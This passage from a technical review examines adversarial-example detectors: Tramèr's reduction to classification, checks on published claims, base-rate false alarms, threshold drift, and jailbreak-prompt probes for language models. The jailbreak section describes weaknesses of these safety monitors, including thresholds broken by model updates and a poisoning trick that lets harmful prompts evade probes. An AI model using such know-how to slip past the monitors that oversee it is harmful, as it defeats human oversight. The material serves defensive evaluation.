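Detection can still be easier than classification at the same ε, because a classifier only has to be robust at 4/255 to match a detector at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, the best classifier that Tramèr used for comparison had a robust accuracy of 79% at 4/255. The best result at 8/255 cited in *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) is 66.6%. Robust accuracy was therefore roughly 12 percentage points higher at half the distance, although the two figures may come from different networks.

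The constructed classifier may also be impossible to run, even if the original detector needs only a single pass through a network. There are far too many images within 4/255 of the input to check them all. A gradient search could stop at the first image the detector accepts, but it isn't guaranteed to find one.

Tramèr argues that the result is still informative because nobody knows how to use extra computing time during prediction to make a classifier more robust. The limit seems to be data. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, so the difficulty is generalising to new images. The construction uses the trained detector as it is and needs no further data. This argument depends on current knowledge, and finding a way to gain robustness from extra computing time could overturn it.

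The proof also requires a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality. Tramèr points out that the usual measure for adversarial patches, the number of adjacent pixels changed, doesn't satisfy it.

### Checking published claims

Suppose a paper reports a detector with 90% robust accuracy with rejection on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. This implies that a classifier exists, though possibly a slow one, with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best known classifier had 79%. Either the detector implies an unreported breakthrough in robust classification, or the attacks used to test it were too weak.

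Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only error rates, he used the bound

robust accuracy with rejection ≥ 1 − (false positive rate + false negative rate + classifier's error rate),

where the false negative rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector accepts. For one CIFAR-10 detector, these rates were 20%, 19% and 5%, which gives at least 56% at an L2 distance of 4.0. The best classifier at 2.0 had 10%. An AUC on its own gives no useful bound, so he left out papers that reported nothing else.

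The table shows the results for six detectors described earlier.

| Detector | Data, norm and ε | Claimed accuracy with rejection (at least) | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST, L-infinity 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| Ma and colleagues | MNIST, L2 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
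| *The Odds are Odd* | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Xu and colleagues | ImageNet, L2 1.0 | 67% | 54% |

Twelve of the 14 claims exceeded what the best classifiers achieved. One of the two exceptions was the log-odds test from *The Odds are Odd*, but later attacks broke it, so passing the check is weak evidence that a detector works.

Failing the check doesn't always mean that a paper reported false results. Many of the papers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated the resulting detection rates as estimates of the worst case. A designer could reply that the paper claimed success only against those attacks. The check refutes only the stronger interpretation that the detector would withstand any attack of that size.

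### The check applied to newer detectors

The same comparison works for the verifier in *Learning to Verify* because Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested it on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 against attackers who knew the whole system. The classifier mislabels 7.0% of clean images, the verifier wrongly rejects 5.6%, and 57.2% of successful PGD attacks get past it. By the bound, robust accuracy with rejection is at least 30% against that attack.

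In the same tests, at least 96.4% of the attacks produced the intended label, so at least 55% of the correctly classified images ended with a wrong label accepted. This puts the upper limit at about 42% of all test images. Both figures are far below 79%, so the claim is plausible. Letting the attacker aim for any wrong label could only lower the result.

Yun and colleagues added their layer-inconsistency detector to an adversarially trained classifier and report that robust accuracy under an adaptive attack rose from 55.88% to 83.08%. The second figure does not appear to subtract the clean images that the detector wrongly rejects, so it is not robust accuracy with rejection in Tramèr's sense. If the detector's successes were independent of the classifier's, the combined figure would have been 88.10%. The shortfall suggests that the attacks that fooled this classifier were also harder than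 average to detect.

### Attempts to benefit from rejection

Palumbo and colleagues implemented the second construction by taking an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and rejecting any input whose label PGD could change within a small radius. At 8/255, robust accuracy was 44.8% without rejection and 63.4% with rejection, under an attack also designed to avoid rejection. But in a separate comparison of attacks on a network of this kind, their strongest attack reduced robust accuracy with rejection to 45.8%. The two results are hard to reconcile, and if the lower one is right, rejection barely improved robust accuracy.

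They then combined rejection with transduction, in which the defender sees the unlabelled test images, attacked or not, before training the final network. The combination can in theory tolerate perturbations three times as large as transduction alone can, although the algorithm in the proof may fail to find a suitable classifier. In experiments, it reached 73.9% at 8/255, which passes Tramèr's check.

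Transduction probably explains little of that gain. Leaving the test images out of training reduced the result only to 72.5%, whereas removing rejection reduced it to 51.6%. The attacker also had to attack substitutes for the final network, because the defender trained it after the attack using private random choices. A similar network that the attacker could access directly did much worse, so secrecy may explain much of the 72.5%.

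*Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) proves that systems that can reject inputs face a trade-off between performance on ordinary inputs and robustness, no matter how they choose which inputs to reject.

### When computing time separates the tasks

Tramèr's equivalence ignores computing time, and the two tasks can differ in difficulty when time is counted. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) studies a detector called Counter-Attack, which attacks each input it receives and rejects the input if the attack succeeds within ε. If the attack is exact, the detector rejects every perturbation of up to ε that changes the label, because the original image lies within ε of the perturbed one and has a different label.

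Running Counter-Attack exactly is NP-hard. Evading it with a perturbation larger than ε is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class whose hardest problems are thought to stay hard even if NP problems could be solved instantly. For an ordinary classifier, the attacker has the advantage because finding an adversarial example is NP-complete, while finding weights that make a network robust on even one input is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. These are worst-case results, and Marro and Lombardi expect evasion to be easy in practice when the perturbation is much larger than ε. Counter-Attack also rejects every input if the underlying classifier has no robustness, so it cannot replace robust training.

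An approximate version may be practical to compute, but it loses the guarantee. On small networks, the closest adversarial example that a pool of standard attacks found was on average only 2% to 5% farther away than the true closest one.

With cryptography, detecting adversarial examples could take much less computation than classifying them. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) defines robustness against attackers with limited computing time. One way to achieve this is to require a valid digital signature on every input. If a camera signs each picture, a detector can reject altered pictures by checking the signature, without recognising anything in them. Working out what an altered picture originally showed would be as hard as before. *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* (2019) also relies on the attacker's limited computing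 time, to protect a classifier that may abstain.

*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task for which a highly robust classifier exists, but no efficient algorithm can learn one under a standard cryptographic assumption. Tramèr notes that his reduction does not show that a robust detector is equally hard to learn for this task, because the reduction would turn the detector into a classifier that is inefficient. It is not known whether an efficient detector exists for the task.

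Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, compare detection with mitigation, where the defender may either flag an input or answer it correctly. For classification, they prove that the two are equivalent without the extra computing time or the halved distance. This is consistent with Tramèr's construction needing a slow search, because Gluch and Goldwasser's mitigating defender may still flag an input instead of classifying it. To turn mitigation into detection, the defender computes a second answer and flags the input if that answer differs from the model's. Since an input has only one correct label, the model is wrong whenever it disagrees with a correct second answer.

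That argument fails for generative tasks, such as answering a prompt, where two different answers can both be valid. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a task in which every valid answer to a question is itself a harder question. An attacker feeds the model's answers back to it until one is too hard for it to answer. Under several cryptographic assumptions, no efficient detector can reliably flag such questions, even with far more data than the model was trained on. Yet a defender can answer them correctly by drawing fresh data amounting to about the square root of the original training set's size. In this artificial task, detection is harder than giving a correct answer. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2025) studies the related problem of removing backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model) without first detecting them.

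## False alarms and unfamiliar inputs in use

A detector that does well in laboratory tests can be of little use in practice, even if no attacker tries to evade it. These tests often contain about as many attacked inputs as ordinary ones, but attacks are probably rare in most real systems.

### When attacks are rare

Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. A million inputs then contain 100 attacks and 999,900 ordinary inputs. The detector catches 95 attacks and raises 9,999 false alarms, so only 0.9% of its alarms are real. In a test with equal numbers of attacks and ordinary inputs, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

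If π is the share of inputs that are attacks, the share of alarms that are real is

π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. In the example, catching all 100 attacks would only raise this share to 1.0%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 8.7%. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.01%.

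People often overlook how rare an event is when they interpret a test for it, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) considered a small computer network that logs a million records a day, 20 of them caused by intruders. A detector that flagged all 20 would still need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson believed that if few alarms were real, the security officer would soon learn to ignore them all, even with time to check each one.

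### What the AUC hides

Two invented detectors show why the AUC is a poor guide here. Both have an AUC of 0.9.

| Detector | Scores | True positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% of attacks score above every ordinary input, and the rest score like ordinary inputs | 80% |
| B | 10% of ordinary inputs score above every attack, and the rest score below every attack | 0% |

Detector A can catch 80% of attacks without any false alarms, while Detector B catches no attacks until its threshold is so low that it also flags 10% of ordinary inputs.

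*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes a real case like detector B. The paper studies methods that guess whether a model was trained on a particular example. One simple method was right 60% of the time on a balanced test, but it did no better than chance at any false positive rate below 20%, and at a rate of 0.1% it found no training examples. The paper recommends reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and the whole ROC curve on a logarithmic scale.

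This measure doesn't depend on how common attacks are, which testers often don't know. A user still has to take the frequency of attacks into account, and *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) makes the same point about the frequency of training examples.

### Three kinds of unusual input

A score based on distance from the training data measures how unusual an input is but doesn't identify the reason. The table gives three reasons why an input to a road-sign classifier might be unusual.

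| Kind of input | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | A stop sign with a computed perturbation | Reject it or recover the true label |
| Unfamiliar but harmless | A stop sign photographed with a new, coarser camera | Accept it if the classifier can cope, otherwise retrain |
| Rare but valid | A stop sign half covered by ivy, like a few in the training data | Accept it |

Out-of-distribution inputs come from a different source than the training data. A sign covered by ivy may lie far from most training images without being out-of-distribution. Rare inputs can therefore account for most of the false alarms. If 0.5% of a clinic's scans show a rare condition, a detector could flag every one of them and still have an overall false positive rate below 1%.

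Several studies have found that attack detectors also react to changes that aren't attacks. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019) reports that its detectors almost always flagged visual corruptions of handwritten digits that did not seem to affect people. These flags were still useful, because leading classifiers misclassified many of the corrupted digits. *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions* (2020) reuses its attack score to measure how much a change in the data harms a classifier. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the score separated those on which the corruption had harmed the classifier from those on which it had not. Such a score can warn of a likely error without showing that an attacker caused it.

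Conversely, a detector built for unfamiliar inputs may miss attacks. *Adversarial Profiles* (2020) uses one method for both and reports catching at least 92% of out-of-distribution inputs but only 59% of adversarial examples on MNIST. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Multiple Semantic Label Representations* (2018), a method also used for both caught 62% of adversarial examples and wrongly rejected 15% of ordinary inputs. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) found that out-of-distribution detectors rarely flag images that PGD has changed by at most 1/255. The paper argues that they shouldn't, because an image changed so little still belongs with the familiar data.

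These detectors don't reliably flag unfamiliar photographs either. *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning* (2020) tested a Mahalanobis detector set to accept 95% of images from Tiny-ImageNet, the collection its classifier was trained on. The detector rejected every handwritten digit and every image of pure noise, but accepted 92.3% of the photographs from another collection.

### Thresholds that stop holding

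A developer can guarantee a false positive rate if future ordinary inputs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. To allow a false positive rate of α, Yun and colleagues sort the scores of n clean images from lowest to highest and use the score at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold. With 999 images and α = 1%, this is the 990th score. A new image from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 possible ranks, so it has a 1% chance of taking one of the 10 above the threshold. By the same reasoning, guaranteeing a rate of 0.01% takes at least 9,999 clean images.

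The guarantee fails when the source of the images changes. Yun and colleagues set a threshold to give a 5% false positive rate on clean CIFAR-10 images, then altered the images in harmless ways.

| Alteration | False positives, original threshold | False positives, new threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| Contrast | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| Blur | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 35.0% | 5.2% |
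| Pixelation | 78.8% | 4.9% |

Setting a new threshold on images with the same alteration restored the rate each time. But a threshold high enough to tolerate more kinds of harmless input also tends to let more attacks through. Yun and colleagues measured this with a related score that compares each image with its clean original. When they set the threshold on cropped images alone, the detector caught 96.1% of attacks but also flagged 26.6% of mirrored images and 22.3% of noisy ones. When they also used mirrored and noisy images to set it, the false positive rates for all three kinds were between 4% and 6%, but the detector caught only 88.4% of attacks.

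Thresholds set for a lower false-alarm rate can exceed that rate by a larger factor. Yun and colleagues also added random noise of up to 32/255 and kept only the images whose predicted label stayed the same. A threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary images flagged 17.5% of these, about 3.5 times the intended rate. A threshold meant to flag 1% flagged 12.4%, more than 12 times the intended rate.

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) claims that its detector does not mistake natural corruptions for attacks, citing an accuracy of 96.4% and an AUC of 0.99 under Gaussian noise. Yun and colleagues' results suggest that success with one corruption is weak evidence of success with others. AUC also does not show whether a threshold set on clean images still gives the intended false positive rate.

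### Detectors for jailbreak prompts

Language models raise the same problems. A jailbreak prompt is written to make a model produce content it would otherwise refuse to produce. Some detectors look for such prompts in the model's hidden activations, often with an activation probe, a small classifier trained on those activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) explains that probes take less compute than having a second language model read the text, because they reuse features the model has already computed.

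*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tests four detectors that use a model's internal signals, across four chat models and twelve families of published jailbreak prompts. It compares these detectors with perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is, at false positive rates of 5% and 1%. It assumes that the attacker does not try to evade the detector.

The detectors' thresholds were set for a 5% false-alarm rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On ToxicChat, which contains prompts from real users, a detector called MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts, depending on the chat model. On WildChat, another collection of real prompts, the false-alarm rate exceeded 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and chat model.

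The low thresholds had also made the detectors look better at catching attacks. On the chat model Llama-2, MTK caught 96.5% of jailbreak prompts with the Dolly threshold but also flagged 23.6% of harmless ToxicChat prompts. With a threshold set on ToxicChat, its false positive rate fell to 5.4% and its detection rate to 57.0%. The next table gives averages over the twelve families on Llama-2, with thresholds set on real users' prompts.

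| Detector | AUC | Caught at 5% budget | Caught at 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.935 | 57.0% | 12.5% |
| GradSafe (compares gradients) | 0.937 | 69.7% | 22.0% |
| HiddenDetect (examines hidden states) | 0.893 | 48.8% | 7.9% |
| Linear activation probe | 0.950 | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Perplexity | 0.574 | 25.2% | 17.1% |

At the 1% budget, perplexity caught more attacks than MTK, although perplexity's AUC was close to chance. It caught every SAA prompt, all of which end in a suffix of unusual text, but few prompts in most other attack families. Across all four chat models, the best internal detector caught an average of 41.6% of attacks at this budget. If one input in 10,000 were an attack, that detector would catch about 42 of the 100 attacks in a million inputs and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

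Results also differ widely between families, which the averages don't show. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUC of 0.918 for SAA but caught one of 500 SAA prompts when false positives were limited to 5%. On Llama-2, it caught 11.4% of SAA prompts at a false positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. As with detector B, a small group of harmless prompts scored higher than most of the attacks.

MTK finds the harmless and malicious reference prompts closest to a new prompt, and flags patterns that are unusual for harmless prompts. It therefore measures unusualness more than malice, and its results depend on the reference prompts. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced a quarter of the malicious reference prompts with prompts resembling SAA, detection of SAA on Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On a third model, Mistral, the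 same change reduced detection of SAA and cut the average for the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%.

A threshold can also fail when the developer updates the language model. If an update raises every prompt's score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but more harmless prompts exceed the old threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept probes and their thresholds, set for a 1% false positive rate, fixed through updates of public models. In 10 of 18 comparisons, the false positive rate at least doubled. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUC fell by less than 0.006. In one case the scores fell instead, and the share of harmful prompts caught dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%.

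Shire and Kim restored the false positive rate in all nine comparisons where they tried setting a new threshold on stored harmless prompts. However, an attacker could exploit this method by tampering with the stored prompts. Adding 10 high-scoring harmful prompts to a set of 1,000 fills the top 1% of scores and raises the threshold to the level of those scores. The probes then flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

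Attackers who optimise against detectors that use internal signals have evaded them too, as Tehabsim and colleagues note.

### What may follow a flag

A system that rejects every flagged input stops the attacks it detects, but it also turns away ordinary users whose inputs it flags by mistake. Yun and colleagues show this trade-off for FGSM attacks on CIFAR-10. They counted a clean image as handled well if the system accepted it and labelled it correctly, and an attacked image as handled well if the system either flagged it or labelled it correctly.

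| False positive rate | Clean images handled well | Attacked images handled well |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91.8% | 71.4% |
| 5% | 88.5% | 91.5% |

If all errors are equally harmful, the 5% setting is better only when more than about 14% of inputs are attacks. With one attack in 10,000 inputs, it would handle about 20 more attacks per million inputs but fail on about 32,000 more ordinary ones. At that rate, it would be worthwhile only if missing an attack did about 1,600 times as much harm as wrongly rejecting an input.

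Sending flagged inputs to a person avoids most wrongful rejections but takes time. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, uses a rate of 12 alerts per hour for a security analyst. At that rate, the 10,094 alarms in the first example would take about 840 hours, or nearly nine hours for each attack found. Checking a photograph is probably much faster than investigating a network alert. A reviewer who sees a cat in an attacked picture can also supply the right label without noticing the attack.

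Logging a flag without acting on it delays nobody, but the attack goes through. It makes most sense where the harm is reversible or an attacker has to send many inputs. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares batches of as few as 10 recent inputs with clean ones, and suggests that an alarm could trigger other defences or a human inspection. Such a test can reveal a burst of attacks, but it would rarely help with isolated ones. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, about 999 of every 1,000 batches of 10 contain no attack. The test can also raise an alarm over a harmless change in the inputs, because it tests for any difference from the clean data.

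A second, slower check can reduce the work of responding to each alarm. Suppose it clears 99% of the false alarms in the first example and confirms 90% of the real ones. About 100 false alarms and 86 real ones would remain, so nearly half of the remaining alarms would be real. The second check would clear far fewer false alarms if it reacted to the same harmless differences as the first check, such as the coarse pixels of a new camera.
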